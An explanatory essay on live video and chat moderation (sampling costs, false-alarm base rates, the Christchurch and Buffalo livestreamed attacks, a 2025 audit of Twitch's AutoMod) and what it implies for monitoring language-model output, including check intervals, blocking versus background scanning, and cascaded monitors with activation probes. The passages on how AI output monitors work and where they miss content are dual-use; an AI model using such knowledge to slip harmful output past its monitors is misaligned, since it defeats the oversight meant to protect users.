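# What live video moderation teaches about the cost of monitoring AI output

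## How a live stream is checked and what the checking costs

Live video moderation means checking a broadcast against a platform's rules while it is still running. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Twitch (a streaming service owned by Amazon) do this with a mix of software, paid reviewers and viewer complaints. Live streaming made up 18% of downstream internet traffic in the Americas in 2023, according to Freeman's *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (2025).

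Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar job. Users read an answer as the model writes it, and the company wants to stop certain answers, such as instructions for a weapon, before they are complete. Both jobs need a monitor, an automated system that checks content and can flag, hold or stop it. Who can afford to run one on a continuous stream, and what changes when the stream comes from a model instead of a person with a camera?

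eSafety Commissioner's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) reports what five companies told Australia's online safety regulator about their efforts against child sexual abuse. Discord, a chat service with a streaming feature, had no detection on live streams. It said that running models over them at its scale would be "prohibitively expensive" and would hurt its other safety programmes. Google, TikTok and Twitch did run detection on their live streams. The cost depends largely on how closely a platform checks them.

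### What the software looks at

Checking a live stream mostly means looking at a few still images from it. In *Creating Safer Online Communities with AI/ML Content Moderation*, Sharp told developers on behalf of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that analysing every frame of every stream would be very expensive and difficult. He suggested checking samples and alerting a human moderator instead. AWS elsewhere gives two frames per second as an example sampling rate. Video commonly runs at about 30 frames per second, so that rate skips more than nine frames in ten. The loss is tolerable because nudity or a weapon usually stays in view for longer than half a second.

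Platforms check sound, text and user behaviour as well as images. TikTok told the eSafety Commissioner that it used a vision model, a model for sound and language, and a model of user behaviour on its live video. Twitch listed tools that analyse chat, and a scanner that sends images from streams to Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, to look for nudity. Software often checks speech by transcribing the audio and analysing the transcript.

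*Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) distinguishes matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a library of known files, from prediction, in which a trained model judges new material. Matching is the cheapest kind of check, but Twitch told the regulator that it is of little use on its service because live content there is "almost always" new. Twitch needs classifiers, models trained to give content a score or a label such as "violent" or "harmless", and classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar material. Most of a language model's answers are also new text.

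Viewer reports are the remaining signal. Viewers filed 13.3 million reports on Twitch in 2020, about 0.75 for every 1,000 hours watched, and GamesIndustry.biz calculated that fewer than 15% led to enforcement. That percentage is rough, because several viewers may report the same incident and some enforcement starts with software. Reports still matter. Twitch said its own detection and investigations found only about 20% of the child abuse material it identified in early 2023. A report needs no computation to produce, but somebody has to see the harm first, and a reviewer has to spend time on the report. Some services don't let viewers report live streams from within the service. The eSafety Commissioner's *Periodic notice Report 3* noted that Discord still had no in-service reporting for its Go Live streams in the second half of 2025.

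### The price of looking more often

AWS's *Live content moderation using machine learning* gives a price for checking the images in a live stream. A program takes a frame from one channel at a fixed interval, sends it to Rekognition at $0.001 per image, and stops the channel if the image breaks the rules. Image analysis makes up nearly all of the bill; everything else, including storage, costs a dollar or two a month at the slowest setting. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the interval.

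| One frame every | Images in a 31-day month | Monthly cost per channel (AWS) | Average wait for the next frame | Chance that a 5-second incident falls on a frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 89,280 | under $90.50 | 15 seconds | 17% |
| 10 seconds | 267,840 | under $270.50 | 5 seconds | 50% |
| 1 second | 2,678,400 | under $2,700 | 0.5 seconds | 100% |

(AWS's own table labels the daily image counts as monthly ones. The dollar amounts are consistent with the counts here.)

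A bill of $2,700 a month is trivial for a single television channel, but not for a platform open to everyone. Suppose users start 5 million broadcasts a day, each lasting 20 minutes, for a total of about 1.7 million hours of video. At AWS's price, checking one frame every 30 seconds costs $0.12 per hour of video, or $200,000 a day, and checking one frame per second costs $6 million a day. A company of that size would run its own models and pay far less per image, but checking every second would still cost 30 times as much as checking every 30 seconds.

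Stream's *Architecting Real-Time Moderation for Live Video*, a guide from a company that sells moderation software, recommends reducing the number of images by discarding any frame that is nearly identical to the previous one. It puts the combined saving from sampling and discarding duplicates at up to a factor of ten. Discarding duplicates removes more frames from a video of someone talking in front of a bookcase than from a fast video game.

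Unlike video, text from a language model is compact enough for a monitor to read in full. The model produces one token at a time, each about three quarters of an English word, and the system's designers choose how often to stop and check the text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting language models. An answer of 1,000 tokens has roughly 4,000 characters, so that setting means about 80 checks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, documentation for software that passes traffic between applications and models, uses 50 tokens as its example, which would mean 20 checks. Kong says that smaller portions allow a quicker reaction but require more calls to the monitor, which is the same tradeoff as in video.

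### Blocking the content or correcting afterwards

A blocking check must finish before the content is shown or the action is taken. An after-the-fact check runs afterward, so it can only limit further harm by ending the stream, deleting the recording or suspending the account.

Whether a blocking check is possible depends on its latency, the time between the appearance of content and the decision about it. Every delivery system has some delay, and a check that fits inside it adds no wait for the viewer. According to Stream, WebRTC, the technology behind video calls and streams with several hosts, typically delivers in 300 to 800 milliseconds. LL-HLS, which serves large audiences by cutting video into short segments, typically takes 2 to 6 seconds. One Amazon system that the guide describes takes up to half a second to analyze an image and about two seconds from frame to alert. It would usually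 fit within the LL-HLS delay but could not fit within the WebRTC delay.

A platform could gain more time to check streams by delaying every broadcast, as television stations sometimes do. Facebook considered and rejected this in March 2019, after a gunman streamed an attack in New Zealand. Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* gives two reasons. A delay would not help with "millions of Live broadcasts daily", and it would slow the viewer reports that get emergency services to the scene. Mark Zuckerberg gave a third reason in an interview, which Fiegerman (2019) covered for CNN in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Facebook Won’t Delay Livestreams After New Zealand Massacre*. He said that people comment in real time, and that a delay would "fundamentally break what livestreaming is for people".

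The argument that there are too many streams holds for human checkers. A television delay works because a producer is watching the one channel, and nobody can hire a producer for each of several million streams. The argument is much weaker for automatic checks, which could use ten extra seconds on every stream at once. The other two reasons apply to both human and automatic checks.

Freeman built a blocking check for live video and measured the delay. The system cuts the stream into one-second segments, and the server releases each segment to filtered viewers only after an analysis program has approved it. Viewers who want no filter get the stream at once. Filtered viewers ran 994 to 1,005 milliseconds behind, almost exactly one segment. That is close to a minimum, because the test ran on a single machine with a toy detector for flashing lights, and the analysis took hardly any time.

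Freeman also states a condition that applies to any blocking check: analyzing a segment must take less time than playing it. If a one-second segment needs 1.2 seconds of analysis, each segment adds 0.2 seconds to the backlog, and after an hour of video the viewer is 12 minutes behind. Running more machines in parallel can eliminate the backlog, but it costs more.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same two options for a model's text. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock holds each portion until the scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each portion immediately and scans it in the background. Once the scan finds a problem, Bedrock blocks all later portions. Asynchronous mode can't mask personal data because the user has already seen it.

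An AI developer has an easier time here than Facebook did. A model's answer isn't a live event, and delaying the text by a second does little damage. The developer can also slow the model down or stop it partway through, which no platform can do to an event in front of a camera. But live video runs at a fixed speed, while text generation can get faster. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a monitor that reads 50 tokens at a time has one second for each portion. If better hardware raises the speed to 500 tokens per second, the monitor has a tenth of a second, and Freeman's condition becomes ten times harder to meet even though the model writes the same text.

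### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the share of all content that breaks the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the monitor catches. The false positive rate is the share of permitted content that it flags.

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day across the 5 million daily broadcasts, because nearly all the broadcasts are harmless. If a reviewer needs 5 minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts.

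If we assume that one broadcast in 100,000 shows serious violence, that makes 50 a day, and a monitor with 90% recall catches 45 of them. Reviewers then face 5,045 alarms, of which fewer than one in a hundred are real. Raising recall to 100% would barely change this, since only 50 of 5,050 alarms would be real. Most alarms are false because serious violence is so rare, and only a lower false positive rate would make the real share much larger.

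For this reason, Shenkman and colleagues warn that a claim such as "99.9% accuracy" is practically meaningless. The monitor in the example is 99.9% accurate, but a program that flags nothing would be 99.999% accurate and miss every attack. They recommend reporting recall together with precision, the share of alarms that are real.

A large platform could staff 52 shifts. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers at the time of Rosen's statement. Rosen worried that if the software flagged thousands of streams of violent video games, reviewers could miss the real shooting among them. Platforms also have to look for many kinds of harm, each with its own false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, the 52 shifts become 520.

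Real systems can achieve a precision higher than one in a hundred. A Twitch model that looks for adults who may be grooming children produced 318 reports a day in late 2022, and 20% of them, or about 64 a day, led to suspensions. To reach that precision, the monitor in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.0036%, nearly 30 times lower. However, Twitch did not report the model's recall, and a monitor can always raise its precision by flagging only the most obvious cases.

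A false-alarm rate can also mislead if readers don't know whether it is per check or per broadcast. A 20-minute broadcast sampled at two frames per second yields 2,400 images. If each image had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 91% of harmless broadcasts would trigger at least one. For the 80 checks on a model's answer, the figure would be nearly 8%. Errors on neighbouring frames or sentences tend to occur together, so the true figures are lower, but the gap between the two rates can still be enormous.

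### Three formulas

The usual way to save money is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes only suspicious items to a more expensive one. Stream reports that almost every production system for live video ends up with some version of this. For a language model, the natural measure is compute overhead, the computation used for monitoring as a percentage of that used to generate the output. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given figures for the share of computation their own checks use.

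Cascade overhead = c1 + f × c2

Here c1 and c2 are the compute used by the first and second stages, relative to generation, and f is the escalation rate, the share of items that the first stage passes on to the second. With illustrative values of 0.5% for c1, 25% for c2 and 5% for f, the overhead is 0.5% + 5% × 25% = 1.75%, compared with 25% if the second-stage monitor ran on everything. A probe can make c1 very low because it is a tiny classifier that reads the model's internal activations, numbers the model already computes to produce the next token.

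Because harm is rare, f consists almost entirely of the cheap stage's false alarms. A 5% false positive rate would overwhelm human reviewers but is acceptable when the next stage is a machine. The saving reduces recall, since the costly stage never receives the harmful items that the cheap one misses. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful items that reach it, the cascade catches 81% overall.

Whatever the machines leave undecided goes to people.

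Reviewers needed = items × flag rate × minutes per item ÷ minutes worked

The flag rate is the share of all items that reach a reviewer. For the 5 million broadcasts, the formula gives 5,000,000 × 0.1% × 5 ÷ 480, or the same 52 reviewers, generously assuming they review for eight hours without a break. With six hours of reviewing a day, it gives 69. Twitch's 318 daily grooming reports, at the same 5 minutes each, would occupy between three and four reviewers working the full eight hours. Twice as many broadcasts need twice as many reviewers, unless the flag rate or the minutes per item fall.

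Exposure = time to removal × audience

The exposure that an after-the-fact check fails to prevent can be measured in viewer-minutes, the number of viewers multiplied by the minutes before removal. On a stream with 1,000 viewers, a removal after ten minutes means 10,000 viewer-minutes of exposure. Twitch responded to 85% of user reports in under 10 minutes and 96% in under an hour in 2025, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), but those times don't include the wait before somebody files a report. Amazon's image check takes two seconds, plus the wait for the next frame. If the platform checks one frame every 30 seconds, an incident that stays on screen runs for 17 seconds on average, or 283 viewer-minutes on the same stream. Checking one frame per second reduces that to 2.5 seconds, or 42 viewer-minutes, so exposure falls by a factor of about seven for 30 times the cost. Because exposure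 depends on audience size as much as time, a platform gets more for its money by sampling popular streams often and empty ones seldom.

The exposure formula fits model output badly. A chatbot's answer normally has one reader, who may have asked for the harmful part and will not report it. The harm depends on whether usable instructions appeared before the monitor stopped the text. When a model runs commands on a computer as an agent, a single command can do all the harm, for example by deleting a database, so even a check immediately afterward comes too late.

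## Facebook Live and Twitch: two attacks broadcast live, 2019 and 2022

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. On May 14, 2022, a gunman who had copied his methods killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast it on Twitch. Facebook's software did not detect the first broadcast, and no viewer reported it until it was over. Twitch stopped the second within two minutes of the first shots. Copies of both videos still spread widely. New York's Attorney General then proposed that platforms delay some live video until software can check it.

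### Christchurch: no report for 29 minutes

The Christchurch broadcast ran for 17 minutes. Rosen, then a Facebook vice president, wrote that it had fewer than 200 views while it was live and that none of those viewers reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views in total before Facebook removed it, roughly 95% of them after the broadcast ended.

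Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. The police contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m., 48 minutes after the first emergency call, according to a police statement reported by Good Morning America.

The first viewer report of the Christchurch video did not get priority review. Facebook gave priority to reports about videos that were still live, because a reviewer who acts quickly may be able to send help. In 2018 it extended the priority to videos that had ended within the past few hours, but it had so far done this only when the viewer gave suicide as the reason. The Christchurch report came after the broadcast had ended, and the viewer had chosen a different reason. Rosen said that Facebook was reconsidering which categories should get faster review. Giving the report priority might have prevented some of the later views, but it could not have shortened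 the broadcast. It might not have prevented the copies either, because a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site before anyone alerted Facebook.

Facebook's classifiers never flagged the video. Rosen said this was because a classifier needs many thousands of examples to learn a category, and Facebook had enough for nudity and terrorist propaganda but not for massacres filmed by the killer. Such footage also looks like a violent video game.

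Twitch had the same trouble three years later. A former employee told Grayson (2022), in *How Twitch took down Buffalo shooter's stream in under 2 minutes*, that the company had plenty of pornography to train its software on but very little footage of real shootings. The software had to determine very quickly whether a scene looked like violence, whether it looked like a known game, and whether it looked like the violence in a game. A classifier that has seen few real shootings can't learn the small differences between them and a game. The platform must then either accept many false alarms from gamers' streams or set the threshold so high that it may miss a real attack.

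### Buffalo: stopped within two minutes

*The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, reconstructs the Twitch broadcast. The stream lasted just under 25 minutes, and Twitch cut it off less than two minutes after the shooting began. Some news reports give two minutes as the length of the whole stream, which makes Twitch seem to have noticed the channel sooner than it did, but for more than 20 minutes before the shooting there was no violence for an image classifier to detect.

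Twitch had improved a great deal since 2019. In October of that year, a gunman in Halle, Germany, used the service to broadcast an attack, and Grayson reports that Twitch took 35 minutes to remove the stream. In addition to the live viewers, 2,200 people watched a recording that Twitch's system had made automatically.

Twitch would not say how it found the Buffalo stream, for fear of helping future attackers, except that it combined automatic detection, user reports and urgent review by specialists. A week before the attack, Rob Lewington, who ran its safety operations, told Grayson that Twitch always kept a person involved in its decisions. If that was true here, the two minutes included both noticing the attack and having someone confirm it. That was unusually fast by the standard Lewington described: he said that Twitch had, over two years, quadrupled the staff who respond to reports,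 and that it resolved 80% of reports in under ten minutes.

A viewer's report may have alerted Twitch, but a platform can't count on getting one from a small audience. According to Ofcom, at most 28 people watched any part of the Buffalo stream. Suppose each viewer independently has a 1% chance of reporting an attack. The chance of at least one report is then 87% with 200 viewers and 25% with 28.

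The true chance may be lower still, because these audiences were unusual. The Buffalo gunman sent a link to a number of people shortly before he started, and the Christchurch gunman announced his attack on 8chan beforehand. People who follow such links are probably less likely than a random viewer to call for help.

Ofcom nevertheless considers reports more important for live video than for recordings, because automatic tools are less likely to monitor a live stream continuously. It recommends making reports easy to file. Requiring viewers to log in or send an email loses some reports and slows others. Reports are also useful only if paid moderators are on duty when they arrive. One video site, BitChute, accepted reports only from registered users and had moderators only during certain hours. According to Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom receives assurances from BitChute on protection measures*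 (2023), BitChute then opened reporting to everyone, tripled its moderation team and began moderating around the clock.

### One saved copy is enough

In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch attack, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video as users tried to upload them. It removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared, so about 80% of the copies it caught never appeared on the site. Its recall, the share of all copies that it caught, is unknown because nobody knows how many it missed.

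Sonderby explains in *Update on New Zealand* that Facebook fingerprinted the original video so that its systems could automatically remove visually similar ones. Even with the original, matching was difficult because the copies often looked too different. Some users edited the video to defeat the matching. Many others filmed a television or computer screen with a phone, and websites re-cut the footage into new formats. Rosen counted more than 800 visually distinct variants. Facebook therefore also began matching the soundtrack, which often stays the same when the picture changes. It later pledged $7.5 million for university research on detecting altered footage, according to TechCentral.

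The Buffalo video spread just as easily, though far fewer people watched it live. Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022) describes how one viewer saved a copy and passed it on. A copy on Streamable, a small video site, had more than 3 million views before the site removed it. Grayson reports that users shared a link to Streamable 46,000 times on Facebook, where it stayed up for more than ten hours.

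Measuring harm by the live audience leaves out everyone who watches a copy later. Twenty-two viewers watching two minutes of violence makes 44 viewer-minutes. The 3 million views on Streamable would add up to 50,000 viewer-minutes even if each lasted only one second. Checking popular streams more often than nearly empty ones works badly against an attacker whose footage other people want to copy, because a single viewer can save and repost it.

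Twitch could end the stream and delete its own recording but not the files on viewers' computers, so other platforms had to find the copies. Platforms coordinate through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body whose members share fingerprints of terrorist material. The shooting began at 2:30 p.m., according to ADL's *Agnostic About Extremism*, and GIFCT activated its emergency protocol at 4:52 p.m. Members added about 130 distinct videos and 740 distinct images to the shared database before the protocol ended the next evening, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022).

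However, the database could not match links, and Facebook told Ofcom that its users had mainly spread links to footage on other sites. Many small hosting sites are not GIFCT members and can't use its fingerprints. By May 19, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that alerts platforms to terrorist content, had found 105 distinct copies of the video and the gunman's manifesto across 26 platforms.

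Demand for the footage affects how far it spreads at least as much as the speed of removal does. In September 2022 a gunman broadcast part of a series of shootings in Memphis on Facebook Live. GIFCT activated the same protocol as for Buffalo, but the footage spread much less. Ofcom attributes the difference to ideology and a small group of dedicated followers, and thinks the industry's response played very little part. The response may still have helped, since both videos might have spread further without it. When the protocol was next needed, in April 2023, members added fingerprints for only one distinct video, according to GIFCT (2023).

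### Would a broadcast delay help?

Stopping a stream sooner leaves viewers with less footage to copy, but they can still copy what they have seen. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, and its governor, Kathy Hochul, criticized Twitch for this in October 2022, saying that "two minutes is still too much", according to BuzzFeed News. James recommended that streaming services adopt "verification requirements and tape delays" to identify first-person violence before it spread, Mid-Hudson News reported.

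The proposed delay would apply only to streamers who were unverified, had few followers or failed other tests of trust, as FIRE's *In wake of Buffalo shooting, New York AG’s livestreaming policy recommendations threaten …* explains. The Buffalo gunman, who had a tiny audience, is the kind of streamer James had in mind. During the delay, software would look for violent crimes, for instance by listening for gunshots. A platform that refused to take such steps would lose its protection under Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

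Facebook had already rejected a delay in 2019, arguing that it had millions of broadcasts a day and that a delay would make viewers' reports arrive later. Zuckerberg conceded in an interview covered by Fiegerman that a delay "might" have limited the number of views.

The effect of a delay depends on who or what detects the attack. The table shows how much violence viewers would see in four cases. The two-minute response time is roughly Twitch's in Buffalo. The three-second response time assumes software that checks one frame per second, takes two seconds to analyze each frame and recognizes the attack in the first one that shows it.

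| Who notices the attack | No delay | 10-second delay | 2-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a person confirming after 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute 50 seconds | None |
| Software alone, after 3 seconds | 3 seconds | None | None |
| A viewer, with the platform acting 2 minutes after the viewer sees the first shot | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Nobody | Everything | Everything | Everything |

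Delaying the broadcast achieves nothing if the platform relies on viewers to report attacks. They see and report the attack later, so they have watched just as much of it by the time the stream stops. Emergency services also hear about it later, so Facebook's objection is sound in this case. The objection is much weaker when software checks the video, because it can do so as the video arrives and alert a reviewer before any viewer has seen it. Slower reports then matter only for attacks that the software misses.

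Facebook's classifiers did not react during the 17 minutes of the Christchurch broadcast, so a delay would have shown viewers the same footage a little later. James's proposal therefore depends entirely on a working detector.

Facebook's point about the number of broadcasts is also weak when the checks are automatic, and a delay can even save money by letting the software check less often. If the software checks one frame every 30 seconds and takes two seconds to analyze it, an attack can run for 32 seconds before the software reacts, so the delay has to be at least 32 seconds. Checking every second reduces the necessary delay to three seconds but costs 30 times as much.

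The cheaper option does more damage to live streaming. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, points out that Twitch streamers talk with their viewers through chat and earn money from their donations and subscriptions. James would have exempted popular streamers, but FIRE argues that a lengthy delay would make it much harder to become popular. This objection applies no matter who does the checking, but it is weaker when the delay is short. Streams to large audiences often run several seconds behind already, and three more would be a nuisance, but an extra 32 would make viewers wait over half a minute longer for an answer to a question.

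A short delay also leaves no time for a person to confirm the alarm. If Twitch needed up to two minutes with a person involved, a platform with a ten-second delay would have to let software interrupt the stream by itself. FIRE expects this to produce many false alarms, especially from video games, and regards each one as censorship of lawful speech. It compares the task with Content ID, Google's system for finding copyrighted material on YouTube. Content ID's task is easier, because it matches uploads against a library of known works, while a violence detector would have to classify new footage. Even so, Content ID blocks a lot of lawful material because it can't take context into account.

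Platforms could reduce the harm from false alarms by having the software pause a suspicious stream until a person has looked at it. A false alarm would then interrupt the broadcast for a couple of minutes instead of ending it. On a platform with millions of streams a day, even a low false positive rate would mean thousands of interruptions. FIRE wrote in 2022 that no useful detector existed for this purpose. Better detectors would weaken that objection but would not reduce the loss of live conversation.

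Better software would not remove FIRE's other objections. A killer who plans for months could get verified, or use a service that the law exempts. A law with no exemptions might cover video calls between relatives. FIRE also warns that the cost of scanning would keep new platforms out of the market, since James proposed no exception for small companies. The cost may be a problem even for established services, since Discord said that detection on its live streams would be "prohibitively expensive."

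According to Ofcom, the Buffalo gunman compared platforms in his diary, writing that Facebook required viewers to have an account, while on Twitch only the streamer needed one. If a rule had applied only to a few large services, he could therefore have chosen a service it didn't cover. That might still have helped if the alternatives were harder to use or had fewer viewers, but a small audience does little to limit the harm from footage like this.

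### What platforms and lawmakers did instead

James's recommendations had no legal force, and part of her plan needed Congress to change Section 230. Law & Crime reports that she wanted a federal agency to define the "reasonable steps" platforms must take to keep their protection. Such rules would have settled how long a delay should be and whom it should cover. FIRE notes that Chinese regulators had already recommended something similar to her broadcast delay, in September 2022.

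Families and survivors in Buffalo sued social media companies, including Facebook, Twitch and Amazon. They argued that the companies had helped to radicalize the gunman, which is a different complaint from failing to stop the broadcast. In July 2025 a New York appeals court dismissed the lawsuits by three votes to two (Goldman, 2025, *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*). The majority held that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the companies. The case then went to the state's highest court, where the Knight Institute (2026) filed a brief in July 2026 on whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms.

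Ofcom, the British regulator, decided not to open formal investigations into Twitch, TikTok or BitChute after the Buffalo attack. It has since told platforms to have a plan for stopping illegal content from spreading in a crisis, according to Newswav's *Tech firms must act to stop spread of illegal content*. GIFCT has also replaced the protocol it used for Buffalo. Its *Incident Response Activity* describes the new protocol, which still lets members share fingerprints of an attacker's video.

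Facebook responded to the Christchurch attack by restricting who could broadcast live. In May 2019 it introduced a "one strike" policy that suspended people from Live for a set period, such as 30 days, the first time they broke its most serious rules. Good Morning America reports that Facebook had previously blocked users only if they kept breaking the rules. The new policy can't stop an attacker who has no previous violations.

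YouTube and TikTok require a minimum number of followers as well as a minimum age. At the time of Ofcom's review, YouTube required adults to have at least 50 subscribers to stream from a phone, and users under 18 to have at least 1,000. Such a rule takes almost no effort to enforce and reduces the number of streams the platform has to check. It also keeps harmless newcomers from streaming at all, which burdens them more than the delay James proposed.

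## Twitch's automatic chat filter and the audit of 2025

Twitch also has to check what viewers write in the public text chat beside each video. A tool called AutoMod can stop a message before anyone reads it. In 2025 an outside audit found that AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful comments in its tests, even at the strictest setting. AutoMod also stopped most of the harmless sentences that contained sensitive words. Volunteers who moderate individual channels deal with many of these errors.

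### How AutoMod holds a message

When it launched AutoMod, Twitch (2016) explained that people sometimes read abusive messages before a moderator could remove them. AutoMod is a blocking check that scans each message before it appears in chat. If it flags a message, it notifies the sender that moderators will review it, and the channel's moderators then allow or reject it. Unflagged messages appear immediately.

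Each streamer decides how strict the filter, AutoMod, should be. Twitch's developer documentation lists eight categories, such as misogyny, bullying and swearing, each with levels from 0 (no filtering) to 4. A streamer can also choose one overall level, which sets all eight. Overall level 3, for example, filters racism at level 3 and bullying at level 2 but does not filter swearing. The default is level 1, according to Technipages. Twitch told Digiday that more than 80% of channels use AutoMod (*As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*). In 2017 the tool screened about 20% of all chat, according to Twitch's *AutoMod 2.0* (Petrocelli, 2017).

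Live chat leaves little time to check messages because most of them are reactions to what is happening on screen. A joke about a missed shot is no longer funny a minute later. The software therefore has to screen every message almost instantly, while a person can take several seconds to review each of the few it holds.

Suppose a channel has 10,000 viewers and each writes one message every five minutes, so the chat receives 2,000 messages a minute. A moderator who needs three seconds per message can read 20 a minute, so approving everything in advance would take 100 moderators. If AutoMod holds 1% of the messages, one moderator can just keep up. This arrangement is a cascade, with AutoMod as the first stage and a person as the second. Moderators can still delete a hateful message that AutoMod misses, but only after it has appeared.

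### What the audit found

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod on streams that only they could see. One program sent comments to the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held. The team used more than 107,000 comments from four collections that labelled comments as hateful or harmless. Including repeats, it sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025.

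For the main test, the researchers set AutoMod's four discrimination filters to the maximum level. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of harmless comments that got through.

| Collection | Contents | Hateful comments stopped | Harmless comments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Comments that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
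| ToxiGen | Machine-written comments, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter posts, with the hatred expressed indirectly | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, a deliberately difficult collection, AutoMod stopped hateful and harmless comments at the same rate, so it did no better than chance. On ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus, it rarely stopped a harmless comment but let through more than nine in ten hateful ones. The 9% false alarm rate for SBIC is probably too high, because the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. Some of the posts counted as harmless had offended most annotators.

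A stricter setting barely helped against indirect hate. Going from level 1 to level 4 raised recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus from 5.3% to 6.4%.

AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hateful messages. The researchers took 110 offensive posts that it had missed, none containing a slur, and replaced the names of the groups with slurs. AutoMod then stopped all 110. Slurs are a good reason to stop a message, but these posts were already hateful without them. Lightly disguised sensitive words also often got through, although AutoMod caught nearly all disguised versions of a few very common slurs.

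Some messages vanished without showing up in either record. Most contained slurs, and the researchers concluded that a separate Twitch-wide filter had removed them before they reached AutoMod. With AutoMod's own filter for race and religion turned off, the Twitch-wide filter accounted for 37% of the anti-Black hate that Twitch still blocked in two of the collections, compared with 6% of the anti-Jewish hate and 9% of the anti-Muslim hate.

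AutoMod's reliance on particular words also causes false alarms. Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive terms when people clearly use them in an empowering way. To test this, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmless sentences with them. AutoMod stopped 89.5% of the sentences at level 2 and 98.5% at level 4. Elsewhere in the audit, it held the message "All LGBTQ people should live freely".

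AutoMod would stop far less of ordinary chat, since every test sentence contained a phrase the researchers picked for being sensitive. A moderator could also have released the held messages, but in a channel with no moderator present, holding a message has the same effect as deleting it.

Shukla and colleagues also conclude that AutoMod ignores the rest of the conversation. It stopped 35 of 100 hateful comments, and stopped the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is weak evidence, because the added comments were unrelated to the hateful ones, so a filter that did consider the conversation might well have produced the same result.

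The tests may make AutoMod look somewhat worse than it is in practice. They used only the discrimination filters, and a channel that also filters hostility might stop more. None of the four collections consists of Twitch chat, either. USC Viterbi's *Cooling Down the Hot Takes on Twitch* (2023) describes an earlier study that used 4,583 real Twitch comments that human moderators had acted on. Such comments would make a more realistic test, but they leave out whatever the moderators missed.

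### Is speed to blame?

The audit can't show that time pressure causes the errors. Shukla and colleagues mention the demand for quick decisions, but did not measure AutoMod's response time or compare a faster version with a slower one.

The audit's comparison with language models suggests that a better filter could be fast enough for live chat. Seven open models received Twitch's guidelines and 10,000 comments, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24%. The smallest model has about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and needs roughly 4 billion arithmetic operations per token. If the guidelines and a comment total 1,000 tokens, checking the comment takes about 4 trillion operations. A data-center chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second would finish in 0.04 seconds, a delay too short for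 chat users to notice.

The models' advantage over AutoMod is smaller than their recall suggests, because most of them also raised more false alarms. Judging by the published scores, they flagged between 19% and 37% of the harmless comments, compared with about 17% for AutoMod. A chat that held back a third of its harmless messages would be unusable. But two of the models had nearly the same false positive rate as AutoMod and caught more than three times as much hate. Training on the four collections, which were already public, may have raised all the models' scores.

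Live chat may instead make a good filter too expensive. Twitch would have to run the model on every message, and because messages can't wait in a queue, it would need enough machines for the busiest moment of the day. The audit has no data on cost. Other possible explanations are that AutoMod's design is out of date or that Twitch prefers a filter that rarely interrupts chat.

Similar errors occur outside live chat. Shukla and colleagues cite Hartmann and colleagues' study of commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, which customers can use for any kind of text. Most of those services also missed indirect hate and flagged harmless uses of sensitive words.

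Twitch could also use a slower model to check messages again after they appear. Its software lets moderators delete a message up to six hours after it is posted, so the model could remove abuse that AutoMod had missed. Some viewers would already have seen it, but deleting it would still spare people who joined later.

### Twitch's response

Shukla and colleagues sent Twitch their findings before publication. They report no reply, and Twitch does not appear to have answered publicly.

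Twitch has since changed some of the tools around AutoMod. Gaming Careers' *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation* describes a 2025 test of a page where streamers can type a phrase and see whether their settings would allow, hold or block it. A streamer could use the page to find harmless phrases that AutoMod stops, but it doesn't improve how the filter handles context. Twitch also finished introducing prompts that year that ask people to reconsider a potentially harmful message before they send it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report under code of conduct*. There is no sign that either change was a response to the audit.

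### Who pays for the moderators

Twitch's paid staff mainly handle complaints. Digital Policy Alert reports that the company received 470,558 notices about hate speech in 2025 and took 45,368 enforcement actions under its rules. It acted on only 1,662 further cases on its own initiative. Moderators appointed by the streamers read the chat day to day, and most of them work for free.

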